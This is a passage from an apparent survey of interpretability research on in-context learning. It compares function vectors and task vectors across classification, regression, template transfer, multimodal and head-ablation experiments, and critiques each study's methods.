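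| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 82 | 59 | 60 | 61 | 86 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 70 | 70 | 74 | 83 | 49 | 69 | 66 | 79 |
| Average | 59 | 60 | 69 | 83 | 63 | 67 | 71 | 83 |

The task vector scores higher in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The function vector scores higher in the other two, by 0.3 points on Subj in Llama 2 and by under three points on TREC in Llama 3.1. On Subj, Llama 2 does no better with either vector than guessing between two labels.

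The task vector closed 43% of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy in Llama 2 and 38% in Llama 3.1, while the function vector closed 4% and 17%. In Llama 3.1, the function vector gained an average of 3.3 points over zero-shot accuracy, but three quarters of that came from TREC. Its mean gain on the other seven benchmarks was about 0.9 points.

It is hard to judge how much of this comes from the function vector's settings. The results on 36 models show how much accuracy the method can lose with too few heads or the wrong strength, and a default that works for antonyms may be far from the best setting for film reviews. Still, if the vector carried most of what the model gets from its demonstrations, scores this close to zero-shot accuracy on seven or eight benchmarks would be surprising.

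A more specific reason may be that classification prompts don't specify the label words, and much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from showing them. Heads that mainly convey the set of labels would score low in the ranking on shuffled-label prompts, but a whole hidden state includes their output. This would explain the pattern, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm it.

Overwriting the hidden state with a task vector is also faster. On Llama 3.1 8B, Kwon and colleagues needed 199 seconds to extract a function vector and 28 seconds to extract a task vector. Each query then took 0.061 seconds with the function vector and 0.024 seconds with the task vector, compared with 0.224 seconds with the demonstrations in the prompt.

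#### Letting the vector depend on the query

The best results in the study came from neither method. Kwon and colleagues propose a linear task vector, which adds a different vector for each query. They run the model on 256 unlabelled queries, once with the demonstrations and once without, and record the final hidden state each time. They put the states without demonstrations into the columns of a matrix $H$, and the changes that the demonstrations cause into the columns of $Y$. Then they find the matrix that best predicts the changes:

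$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W}\ \lVert Y - WH \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2$$

The first term is the prediction error, summed over all entries, and the second keeps the entries of $W$ small. For a new query with final hidden state $h$, the method adds $W^{*}h$.

Average accuracy rose to 79% in Llama 2 13B and 75% in Llama 3.1 8B, which closes 85% and 62% of the gap. This suggests that a good part of what demonstrations do for classification depends on the query, which a function vector can't capture because it is the same for every query. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the linear method uses few-shot runs on 256 extra queries and acts after the last layer, where it can shift the answer directly without getting the model to carry out the task.

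#### Regression reverses the order

Kwon and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on two numerical tasks. Each demonstration pairs an input with the output of an unknown function, and the model has to estimate the output for a new input. These tasks are scored by error, so lower is better.

| Method | Squared error, linear function | Squared error, ReLU function |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 3.97 | 3.33 |
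| Function vector | 5.23 | 3.63 |
| Task vector | 5.97 | 4.05 |

(A ReLU function is zero for negative values and linear for positive ones.)

The function vector does better on both tasks. Its excess error over few-shot prompting is 1.26 for linear functions and 0.30 for ReLU functions, compared with 2.00 and 0.72 for the task vector. The advantage of overwriting on sentence classification therefore doesn't extend to every kind of task. This may be because a single hidden state keeps traces of the dummy query's answer. These traces may not be enough to change the label in a classification task, but any shift towards the wrong number increases squared error.

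### What a fair test would hold fixed

The evidence so far mixes up the contents of the vector, the way of inserting it and the effort spent on tuning. A fairer test would keep the following the same for both methods:

1. **The source prompts.** Both vectors should come from the same runs of the same model, with the same layout, demonstrations and queries. Either both are averages over 100 prompts, or both come from a single one.
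2. **The tuning.** Each method should get the same number of attempts, and only the chosen setting should count, scored on new queries. It would help to report the default settings too, since a method that works without a search is more useful.
3. **The test queries.** Both methods should face every query, and the results should show separately how many few-shot successes each vector preserves. That would replace the wide ranges calculated above with actual numbers.
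4. **The baselines.** Few-shot and unaided accuracy belong next to every score. Overwriting also needs the control with a hidden state from a shuffled-label prompt, and adding needs the same control with the selected heads' outputs from such prompts.
5. **The kinds of prompt.** Both methods should run on zero-shot and shuffled-label prompts. The original shuffled-label comparison includes an added layer average but no overwriting, so it can't tell us whether the function vector's 90.8% is better than a task vector would manage.

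To find out why one method wins, researchers would also have to compare overwriting with the layer average to adding its centred version.

The comparison also needs more test queries. With accuracies around 70%, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about nine points with 50 queries and about three with 500. Testing both methods on the same queries reduces the error further, because we can then count the queries on which only one method succeeds.

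## Transfer to new templates, ordinary text and conflicting examples

Most zero-shot tests insert a vector into the same prompt layout it was extracted from, such as a query followed by "A:" or an arrow. A vector that represents the task itself should also work in a new layout, in an ordinary sentence, and in a prompt that demonstrates a different task. Todd and colleagues tested function vectors in new layouts and in sentences, while Hendel and colleagues tested task vectors against conflicting demonstrations, so there are few direct comparisons of the two methods outside the original layouts.

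### New templates

A template is the fixed text around a prompt's inputs and outputs. Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors using their usual template ("Q:" and "A:"). They then added the vectors at layer 9 of GPT-J to prompts in 20 other templates, such as "Input: … Output: …", "x: … f(x): …" and a version with an arrow. The table shows average accuracy in percent over the six main tasks, and the share of the gap to 100% that the vector closes.

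| Prompt | New templates, unaided | New templates, with vector | Gap closed | Gap closed in the usual template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled-label | 32.3 | 76.2 | 65 | 85 |
| Zero-shot | 6.2 | 40.0 | 36 | 55 |

Todd and colleagues describe these scores as similar to those in the usual template. That seems a bit generous, since accuracy fell by about 15 points with shuffled labels and 17 points on zero-shot prompts. The results also varied much more. On zero-shot prompts, the standard deviation was 16.7 points, compared with 1.7 in the usual template, so some of the scores averaged to get 40% must have been far lower.

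Part of the drop may come from the templates rather than the vector. GPT-J might do worse in an odd layout even with intact demonstrations, and few-shot scores for each new template would show how much. However, the new templates closely resemble the old one. They change the labels and spacing, but each still presents an input and then a cue for a short answer.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, varied the wording more. The study used 12 tasks with eight templates each, including sentences like "The opposite of {X} is" and questions like "What is the antonym of {X}?". It tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. For every ordered pair of templates, Nadaf extracted a vector with one and tested it with the other, which makes $8 \times 7 \times 12 \times 6 = 4{,}032$ pairs across all tasks and models. On the base Llama model, performance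 fell by less than ten points for plurals, antonyms and the past tense when the template changed. The largest drop was about 18 points, for translation into Spanish.

Nadaf calls these vectors function vectors, but they are average differences between the last token's hidden states on few-shot and zero-shot prompts, computed without selecting heads. The results therefore concern vectors taken from whole hidden states and added to the model's hidden states rather than replacing them. They are also weaker evidence of portability than the number of pairs suggests, because every template names its task, as in "What is the antonym of hot?" Steering also worked best on tasks where the models already did well zero-shot, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. The vectors raised accuracy by 25 to 41 points on average, but perhaps mainly by strengthening a task that the prompt had already specified.

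Hendel and colleagues used the arrow layout in all their experiments. In principle, a new template should interfere less with overwriting than with adding, because the task vector replaces whatever the model computed at the unfamiliar last token. The later layers would still have to find the query among unfamiliar labels. An experiment with the same 20 templates would test this directly and take little compute.

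### Ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues also placed the query in ordinary sentences and let GPT-J continue them. With the antonym vector, the model completed "When I think of maximum, I usually" with "think of minimum". Without the vector, it wrote about the maximum number of people.

They added the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated. A completion counted as correct if a simple text search found the right answer within the first five tokens, or the first ten for country capitals. The antonym vector scored between 46% and 68% in five sentence frames, while GPT-J without the vector never exceeded 3%. The table shows the results for all six tasks, in percent, averaged over the frames (five for most tasks, three for capitals).

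| Task | Zero-shot prompt, with vector | Sentences, unaided average | Sentences, average with vector | Lowest frame | Highest frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48 | 1 | 57 | 46 | 68 |
| Capitalise a word | 71 | 7 | 87 | 76 | 98 |
| Country to capital | 83 | 12 | 67 | 57 | 72 |
| English to French | 45 | 0 | 40 | 19 | 51 |
| Present to past tense | 20 | 0 | 49 | 16 | 67 |
| Singular to plural | 47 | 0 | 70 | 36 | 83 |

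On four of the six tasks, the vector did better in sentences than on the bare zero-shot prompt, but differences in scoring probably explain much of this. On a zero-shot prompt, only the first generated token counts. In a sentence, the model has several tokens in which to produce the answer, and the vector acts on each of them. Comparing the two sets of scores therefore can't show that the vector transfers to prose without loss. The gain over the unaided model in sentences is more convincing, because both were scored with the same text search.

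The results depend a lot on the frame. "When I think of x, I usually" gave the lowest score on capitalisation, French, the past tense and plurals. One likely reason is that the model tends to write "think of" first, which uses up two of its five tokens. Similar completions with an English-to-Spanish vector suggest another reason. The model continued "When I think of shoes, I usually" with "pense sobre zapatos", so it switched to Spanish for the verb as well as the query. The vector seems to promote translation of whatever word comes next, which depends on the sentence.

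The frame "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" calls for a synonym, but GPT-J with the antonym vector still gave the antonym 53% of the time, as in "The word erroneous can be understood as a synonym for correct." This rate is well within the range of the other frames, so the explicit synonym wording seems to have made little difference.

Todd and colleagues also noticed that, with the French vector, the model sometimes continued in French after answering the query, as it did after translating "link" as "lien". They take this as a sign that the vector captured more than the word-translation task that produced it. A simpler explanation is that they added the vector again at every step, and that French text tends to continue in French anyway. Adding the vector only once, at the end of the prompt, would help separate these explanations.

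#### Why overwriting may suit sentences less

Hendel and colleagues report no test in ordinary sentences, where overwriting would probably do worse. Their task vector comes from an arrow, where the next token should be the answer. After "I usually", the sentence needs a verb before the answer, but overwriting the last hidden state would erase the local information about what comes next. The model might then write "stand" right after "When I think of sit, I usually". A text search would count this as correct, even though the sentence no longer makes sense.

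Overwriting at every generated token would be worse. If the model had just written "think", the task vector would replace that token's hidden state at layer $L$, and the layers above could no longer get the word's identity from that position. The model might then repeat its answer or continue the sentence incoherently. Researchers could avoid this by overwriting only once, at the end of the prompt, but the vector would then have less influence on an answer that came several tokens later. Adding a vector avoids the problem because it does not replace the hidden state.

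### Prompts that demonstrate another task

In their conflict test, Hendel and colleagues demonstrated one task in the prompt and used a vector from another. They chose pairs of tasks that accept the same inputs but need different outputs. For instance, the demonstrations may show the next letter of the alphabet, as in "a → b", while the vector comes from prompts that capitalize letters. If the query is "f", the correct answer is "g" under the demonstrated task and "F" under the vector's task. The table gives accuracy in percent.

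| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no vector | Accuracy on the vector's task, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capital letter | 92 | 77 |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95 | 78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96 | 95 |

After the arrow's hidden state is overwritten, the later layers can still attend to the demonstrations, so they could in principle infer the demonstrated task again. Since the model mostly performed the vector's task, these layers seem to rely much more on the arrow's hidden state than on attending directly to the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

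Three pairs of simple tasks are limited evidence for this, however. The scores also don't show what went wrong in the 22 or 23% of cases where the model failed on the first two pairs. If it gave the answer for the demonstrated task, the later layers were probably still using the demonstrations. If it gave an unrelated answer, the vector may have been too weak. On prompts without demonstrations, six of the seven models returned the first item of a list at least 96% of the time with the task vector, and GPT-J did so 74% of the time. Hendel and colleagues don't name the model behind the conflict scores, so a score of 78% could mean that the conflict lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points or not at all. They suggest that the demonstrations may have lowered it somewhat.

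No one seems to have run exactly this test on function vectors. The closest experiment is in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026). Its prompts contain three examples of one task, such as antonyms, then two of English–French translation, and then a query. Models normally continue with translation. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B assigned a 49% probability to the first piece of "salé" and only 2% to "sweet". Adding the antonym function vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points.

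This was an easier test in one respect, because the prompt already contained three antonym examples. The vector only had to make the model favor one of two tasks that the prompt demonstrated, whereas the Hendel prompts contained no examples of the vector's task. Opiełka and colleagues also multiplied the function vector by 10 for this model, after searching over several strengths and numbers of heads, so the result is little evidence of what an unscaled function vector would do. A matching test would use the three Hendel pairs, apply both kinds of vector in the same model, and count how often each competing answer appears.

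### Multiple-choice questions and other languages

The 20 templates tested on GPT-J were all open-ended, but Opiełka and colleagues varied the format more. They wrote each of seven relations (antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals) as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

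They then compared function vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Vectors for the same relation had a similarity near 0 when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Within one type of question, the average similarity in Llama 3.1 70B was 0.90, even though the prompts covered seven relations. So an antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts was more similar to a plural vector from multiple-choice prompts than to an antonym vector from open-ended ones. The pattern remained when the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with a word instead of a letter.

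#### What near-orthogonality implies

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", with no shared part that a linear comparison could pick up. Their own figures leave more room for a shared part than this suggests. Suppose that every function vector is the sum of a format part $f$ and a task part $t$, and that all the different parts are orthogonal to one another. Two different tasks in the same format then have a similarity of

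$$\frac{|f|^2}{|f|^2+|t|^2} = 0.90$$

The same task in two formats has a similarity of

$$\frac{|t|^2}{|f|^2+|t|^2} = 1 - 0.90 = 0.10$$

The second figure assumes that the task part is identical in both formats, yet the vectors are nearly orthogonal because the format part is much larger. This simplified model doesn't prove that a shared part exists. One could test for one by subtracting each format's average vector and checking whether the remainders group by task.

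Some causal results also point to a part shared across formats. Opiełka and colleagues averaged each head's output on prompts in one format and patched it into corrupted prompts in another. In Llama 3.1 70B, patching a single head from multiple-choice into open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 23 points, so the multiple-choice outputs must contain something the model can use in an open-ended prompt. In the opposite direction, the best head raised it by only 2 points, possibly because a multiple-choice answer also requires comparing the options and finding the right letter. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that function vectors have causal effects across formats.

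#### Concept vectors

To look for a signal that doesn't depend on the format, Opiełka and colleagues selected heads by a different criterion:

1. Record a head's output at the last token of all 1,050 prompts.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Make a second list that has a 1 for each pair with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair, whatever the format.
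4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists. A high score means that the head's output groups prompts by relation across formats.

The sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs is a *concept vector*. These heads lie at similar depths to the function-vector heads but are mostly different. In each of the four models, the two top-ten lists shared at most one head. The top-100 lists for Llama 3.1 8B shared 28, though, while two random sets of 100 from its 1,024 heads would share about ten.

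For the earlier "salty" prompt, the next table shows which token's probability rose most, in percentage points, when Opiełka and colleagues added antonym vectors from each format.

| Format that produced the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su", as in "sucré", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English multiple-choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

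The function vector worked best when the source and test formats matched. When they differed, it also carried over the language or punctuation of its source prompts. Vectors from Spanish prompts increased the probability of French answers almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, so they may partly encode "foreign language" in general. The concept vector promoted "sweet" in all three cases.

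Concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts, so they aren't simply better function vectors. They seem to amplify a relation that the prompt already demonstrates, but they can't introduce one. A function vector from the right format is still more useful for replacing demonstrations. The heads that represent a relation most consistently across formats are apparently not the ones that make the model apply it.

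### Vectors from instructions

A prompt can also specify a task in words, as in "Map a country to its capital city". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built function vectors from such instructions and compared them with vectors from examples. They kept the procedure from the Todd paper except for the corrupted prompts. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they replaced each one with random tokens about as probable for the model as the instruction, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task.

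On zero-shot prompts, the instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They did much worse on shuffled-label prompts, where vectors from examples do well. The top 20 heads selected by each method had only 7 in common in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. This overlap is small but above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would share fewer than one on average.

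Davidson and colleagues then built mixed vectors, taking the heads from one method and their average outputs from the other. All of them did worse than vectors that took both from the same method, but the drop was usually smaller with heads selected on instructions and outputs recorded on examples. This suggests that heads that matter for instructions also play some part when the model learns from examples, while the reverse seems less true. Davidson and colleagues see this as support for the view that learning from examples is more basic to language models than following instructions.

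Adding both vectors worked better than adding either one alone in most of the models, as expected if the two carry different information. But in some of these models, adding one vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention rather than the extra information.

Different heads don't necessarily produce different task representations. Two sets of heads could write similar information into the hidden state, or later layers could respond to two different vectors in the same way. Davidson and colleagues point out that they didn't test hidden-state task vectors. A whole hidden state would include the output of both sets of heads, so how well it transfers might depend less on how the prompt specifies the task.

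### From text to images

The most demanding transfer test for hidden-state task vectors moves them from text to images in models that process both. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) gave such models five text examples of a task, such as "Greece : Athens", and saved the last token's hidden state at one layer. They inserted it at the same layer while the model processed an image, such as a picture associated with another country, with no other indication of the task. As in the Hendel procedure, they chose the layer by its accuracy on separate queries.

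They tested three models on six tasks, including country capitals, the Latin names of animals and the colours of foods. The table gives average accuracy on image queries in percent. The models scored 0 or 1% with no examples or vector, and always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 14%. (LLaVA-v1.5 can't learn from image examples.)

| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Vector from text examples | Image examples in the prompt | Vector from image examples |
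|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18 | 32 | – | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9 | 31 | 18 | 20 |
| Idefics2 | 18 | 51 | 43 | 31 |

The vector from text examples beat every alternative in all three models. In Idefics2 it scored 20 points higher than the vector from image examples, although the queries were images. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples produce noisier vectors because the model first has to recognise what each picture shows.

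The comparison with text examples in the prompt makes the vector look better than it is, because with those prompts the models often just described the image or repeated their input. Image examples in the prompt are a fairer baseline, and there the vector leads by 13 points in Mantis-Fuyu and 8 in Idefics2. The absolute scores are also well below the 70 to 80% that task vectors typically reach on word-to-word tasks.

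Some of the scores could come from a vector that carries only the set of likely answers. On naming the flavour of a food, LLaVA-v1.5 scored 31% with the vector, the same as always giving the most common answer. Naming capitals is a much clearer test because no single answer is common. Idefics2 named the right capital 61% of the time with the vector, compared with 11% with the text examples in the prompt, so the vector must have carried something close to the relation itself.

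Luo and colleagues also extracted task vectors from written instructions. Averaging an instruction vector with an example vector reduced the number of examples needed for good accuracy on image queries. Davidson and colleagues found a similar benefit from adding two function vectors. Averaging doesn't make the intervention stronger, as adding can, so the averaging result is somewhat better evidence that instructions and examples contribute different information.

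Head-based vectors have had less testing of this kind. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) extends the Todd procedure to vision-language models such as Flamingo to find out whether a few heads encode relations between things in images. This is a separate question from whether a function vector built from text alone works on an image.

Finally, task vectors can move between related models. Developers made LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 by training the language models Vicuna and Mistral, respectively, to handle images. Luo and colleagues extracted task vectors from the original language models and inserted them into the image-capable versions. Accuracy on image queries was 37% in LLaVA-v1.5 and 52% in Idefics2, slightly above the 32% and 51% with each model's own vectors. The average cosine similarity between vectors was 0.95 for Vicuna and LLaVA-v1.5 and 0.89 for Mistral and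 Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs. The extra training on images thus left the models' task representations largely intact.

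## What each method shows about where the task is encoded

Hendel and colleagues take their vector from the last token's hidden state at one layer, and Todd and colleagues take theirs from a handful of attention heads. Both kinds of vector can make a model perform a task that its prompt doesn't specify, but the experiments don't establish that the model keeps the task in the place the vector came from.

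Overwriting shows that one hidden state at one token contains enough information for the later layers to perform the task, but not which components put it there. Head selection identifies such components. However, a function vector sums outputs from several layers and is added at a single layer, where that sum never occurs in an ordinary run. Its success therefore doesn't show where the model normally reads the task.

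Both methods also test only sufficiency. To find out whether the model needs the state or the heads, researchers have to remove them.

### How both results can be true

By the update rule, the last token's hidden state after layer $L$ already contains the output of every function-vector head up to that layer. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads, the state on a few-shot prompt $p$ splits into two parts:

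$$\mathbf{h}_L(p) = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A},\ \ell\le L} a_{\ell j}(p) \;+\; r_L(p)$$

The remainder $r_L(p)$ contains the token's embedding, the MLP outputs and the outputs of all the other heads. Averaging the first term over many prompts gives the part of the function vector that comes from heads up to layer $L$. Copying the whole state therefore copies most of the head outputs that go into a function vector, as long as most of the selected heads lie below $L$.

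In GPT-J, the state after layer 14 is a sum of 239 vectors, at most ten of which come from the selected heads. Most of those heads lie in the early-middle layers, so the function vector and the task vector probably overlap a lot. The overlap isn't complete, because one of the ten heads is in layer 24. Its output goes into the function vector but can't be in a task vector from layer 14. The state $r_L(p)$ may also contain task information from heads outside $\mathcal{A}$, or from MLPs that have already processed the selected heads' outputs.

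This shows that the two results are compatible, but not that task vectors work because of the function-vector heads. A direct test would replace those heads' outputs with uninformative averages while the model reads the few-shot prompt, then extract the hidden state and insert it as usual. If the model no longer performed the task, the task information in the hidden state would have to come through those heads. Neither of the original papers reports this test.

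### What the accuracy at each layer measures

The two methods work best at similar depths, in the early-middle or middle layers. Among models with 40 layers, Dong and colleagues got the best results from overwriting the hidden state at layer 13 of Llama 13B, and Todd and colleagues add function vectors at layer 14 of Llama 2 13B. Function vectors lose their effect about two thirds of the way through the network, and Todd and colleagues note that this drop is sharpest in the largest models.

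The similar peaks may have different causes. When researchers overwrite the hidden state at different layers, they change both where the vector comes from and where it goes, so low accuracy can mean either that the state lacks the task or that the remaining layers can't use it. A function vector has the same content at every layer where it is added, so its accuracy at each layer depends only on how well the rest of the model can use it there.

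The layer where a function vector works best doesn't show where the model encodes the task. In GPT-J, the vector works at layer 9 even though some of the attention heads it is built from are in later layers. For task vectors, extracting hidden states at one layer and inserting them at another would also separate where the task is encoded from where the model can use it, though researchers would have to rescale the states.

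Todd and colleagues conclude from the late drop that something in the middle layers must act on a function vector before it can have much effect on the output. If the vector simply pushed the output towards certain words, the running sum would carry that push to the end from any layer, and adding the vector late would work as well as adding it early. Instead, late additions have almost no effect. They contrast this with the vectors that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied, which work best in late layers and have little or no effect in early ones. The argument supports the idea that function vectors trigger a computation in subsequent layers, though later work on trained vectors complicates the claim that this computation is non-linear.

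### What happens without the heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether models need their function-vector heads. They compared them with induction heads, which earlier researchers had credited with in-context learning. The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. The procedure was as follows:

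1. Score every head in two ways. The function-vector score is the average indirect effect, measured on 26 tasks. The induction score is much like the prefix-matching score that Todd and colleagues measured on repeated random tokens.
2. Take the top heads by one of the scores, from 1% to 20% of all the heads. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, this is about 10 to 205.
3. Replace each head's output with its average over the whole collection of tasks. The average keeps what the head usually adds but removes what distinguishes one task from another.
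4. Measure accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks that played no part in the scoring, with 100 prompts for each, and compare it with the accuracy after removing random heads.

Removing the function-vector heads generally reduced accuracy more than removing the induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two removals had similar effects. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but mostly because some induction heads were also function-vector heads.

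Induction heads and function-vector heads are largely distinct. Seven of the models had no head in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing many induction heads therefore removes function-vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment without removing the top 2% of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still caused a large drop.

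The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because the researchers chose them for their effect on answers to few-shot-style prompts, but chose induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing doesn't remove this advantage. Still, the result wasn't guaranteed, because a model may not depend on the heads that can supply a task. If it had enough backup heads, removing the top few percent of heads would have had little effect.

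A head can also matter because of what it writes at earlier tokens, where it may help the model interpret the demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt do not specify whether they replaced the heads' outputs at every position. If they did, some of the drop in performance could come from those earlier tokens. Replacing the outputs only at the final token, and separately only at the other tokens, would distinguish the two effects.

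In the same study, Yin and Steinhardt built function vectors from the top 2% of heads and added them to shuffled-label prompts at a third of the model's depth. In most models this recovered most of the accuracy of intact prompts, but in Pythia 2.8B it didn't, even though removing those heads also hurt its performance. They suggest that its heads may be too small, with 80 dimensions each compared with 128 in similar models. A model can therefore depend on certain heads even when adding the sum of their outputs at one layer doesn't restore the task.

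#### Limits of the necessity result

Function-vector heads aren't necessary for everything researchers call in-context learning. An older measure compares how well a model predicts the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text, since a model that uses its context should improve as the text goes on. By this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with size. Yin and Steinhardt think this choice of measure is the main reason earlier work reached a different conclusion.

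Function-vector heads also seem unnecessary for few-shot learning to begin. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and few-shot accuracy starts to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appear only at around step 16,000, so the models can do some tasks from examples well before these heads are strong. Many function-vector heads start out with high induction scores, which fall as their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse, and they speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism. That would fit the correlation between the two scores in fully trained models.

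#### What happens without the state

Nobody has run an equally thorough removal test for the hidden state that Hendel and colleagues extract, but their experiment with conflicting demonstrations comes close. They gave the model demonstrations of one task and inserted the vector for another. The two tasks need different answers, so any answer that is correct for the vector's task is wrong for the demonstrated one. The scores on the vector's task therefore imply that accuracy on the demonstrated task was at most 23%, 22% and 5% in the three task pairs, compared with 92 to 96% without the vector.

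So the model mostly stops performing the demonstrated task when its own state at that token is replaced, even though the demonstrations are still in the prompt. The new vector also pushes the model towards a competing task, so the experiment does more than remove information. Overwriting the state with one from a shuffled-label prompt would be a cleaner test.

### How the examples combine

The heads collect the task at the last token, but they must be collecting something that already exists at the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues studied how much each demonstration contributes, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They first take the function vector $v(p)$ of a single prompt with $n$ examples. They then block the last token's attention to everything except the $i$-th example and the query, and extract the function vector again. This gives a vector $v_i$ for each example. Finally, they fit weights $w_i$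 so that

$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Each position in the prompt gets one weight, shared by all the prompts in a batch. The reconstructed vectors were close to the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The examples' vectors explained at least 87.5% of the variation.

Part of this is expected, because an attention head's output is always a weighted sum of contributions from individual tokens. Vectors for the same task also have much in common, which raises the cosine similarity of almost any combination. When inserted into zero-shot prompts, the reconstructed vectors recovered most of the accuracy of the real ones. This result is more informative because it shows that the sum keeps what makes the vector work. Dong and colleagues similarly conjectured that a task vector acts like a weighted blend of the demonstrations, but here the researchers measured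 the blend directly in the heads' outputs.

The weights depend on the other examples. Wang and colleagues mixed examples that identify the task with ambiguous ones, such as "put → put", which could illustrate either the past tense or copying. They compared the ordinary model with a version in which the examples couldn't attend to one another. In prompts with ten past-tense examples, three of them unambiguous, those three received 32% of the selected heads' attention to the examples when the examples couldn't attend to one another, close to the 30% they would get if attention were even. The share rose to 61% when the examples could attend to earlier ones.

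Attention between examples can improve a function vector in two ways. It can change how much the heads attend to each example (through their queries and keys), or it can change what they read there (through the values). Wang and colleagues switched each on and off separately and measured the resulting accuracy $F$. With 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the contribution of the first pathway is

$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

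where the first number in each bracket stands for queries and keys and the second for values. This contribution was usually larger than that of the values, and more consistently positive. Changing the values sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

They also tested where the preference for unambiguous examples comes from. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing the examples with unrelated ones when computing the last token's query vector shifted attention away from the unambiguous examples. Replacing only the word to be answered mainly reduced the total attention to the examples. Capitalisation was an exception, because the word to be answered mattered more in that task.

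These results suggest that the model begins to work out the task at the demonstrations, before the function-vector heads gather it into one place. By the time those heads read an example, its tokens already contain information about how it relates to earlier examples. Describing the heads as the place where the model infers the task would therefore leave out these earlier steps. The evidence comes from short word-mapping tasks, mostly with three to ten examples, though a preliminary check with 20 examples on two tasks gave similar results.

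### Which tokens hold the task

Both original methods take their vectors from the last token, so they don't show whether other tokens would work as well. A Google DeepMind team tested this in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, using three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and repeating the main experiments on Qwen3. The prompts used the usual "Q:" and "A:" layout, and the team examined the five tokens that every example shares: "Q", the colon after it, the line break before "A", "A" itself, and the final colon.

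Each token's hidden state was tested in two ways. The first test was whether a linear classifier could use that state alone to identify which of 14 simple tasks the prompt demonstrated. The second was whether the model performed the task when that state replaced the state of the matching token in a zero-shot prompt, using the best layer found for each token.

Once the prompt contained a full example, the classifier was almost perfect at all five tokens, where guessing would be right 7% of the time. Accuracy remained high on nine list tasks that use the same words, so differences in vocabulary could explain only some of this result. On all but a few tasks, overwriting had almost no effect except at the final colon. In Qwen3, overwriting "Q" also seemed to work on some tasks, probably because the first token of the answer sometimes matches the first token of the query.

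The two tests therefore detect different things. Information about the task is present throughout the prompt, but it takes a form the model can act on mainly at the token before an answer. The classifier alone doesn't show that the model uses the task at "Q" or at the line break.

A state that does nothing when it replaces its counterpart in a zero-shot prompt may still contain usable information. Moving the state of the colon after "Q" to the final colon partly restored the task. In Qwen3, inserting the final colon's vector at any of several other tokens could also trigger the task. So a failed transfer can reflect which positions the later layers attend to as well as what the state contains. The tests also left out the example answers, which function-vector heads attend to most and which have no matching tokens to overwrite in a zero-shot prompt.

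To see whether the two kinds of information are related, the team trained classifiers on the other tokens of Gemma 3 27B and tested them at the final colon. The classifiers identified every task correctly except the list operations, where accuracy was 75 to 81%. The model seems to encode the task similarly at many tokens and then add something at the final colon that makes it act on the task.

#### More examples and counting

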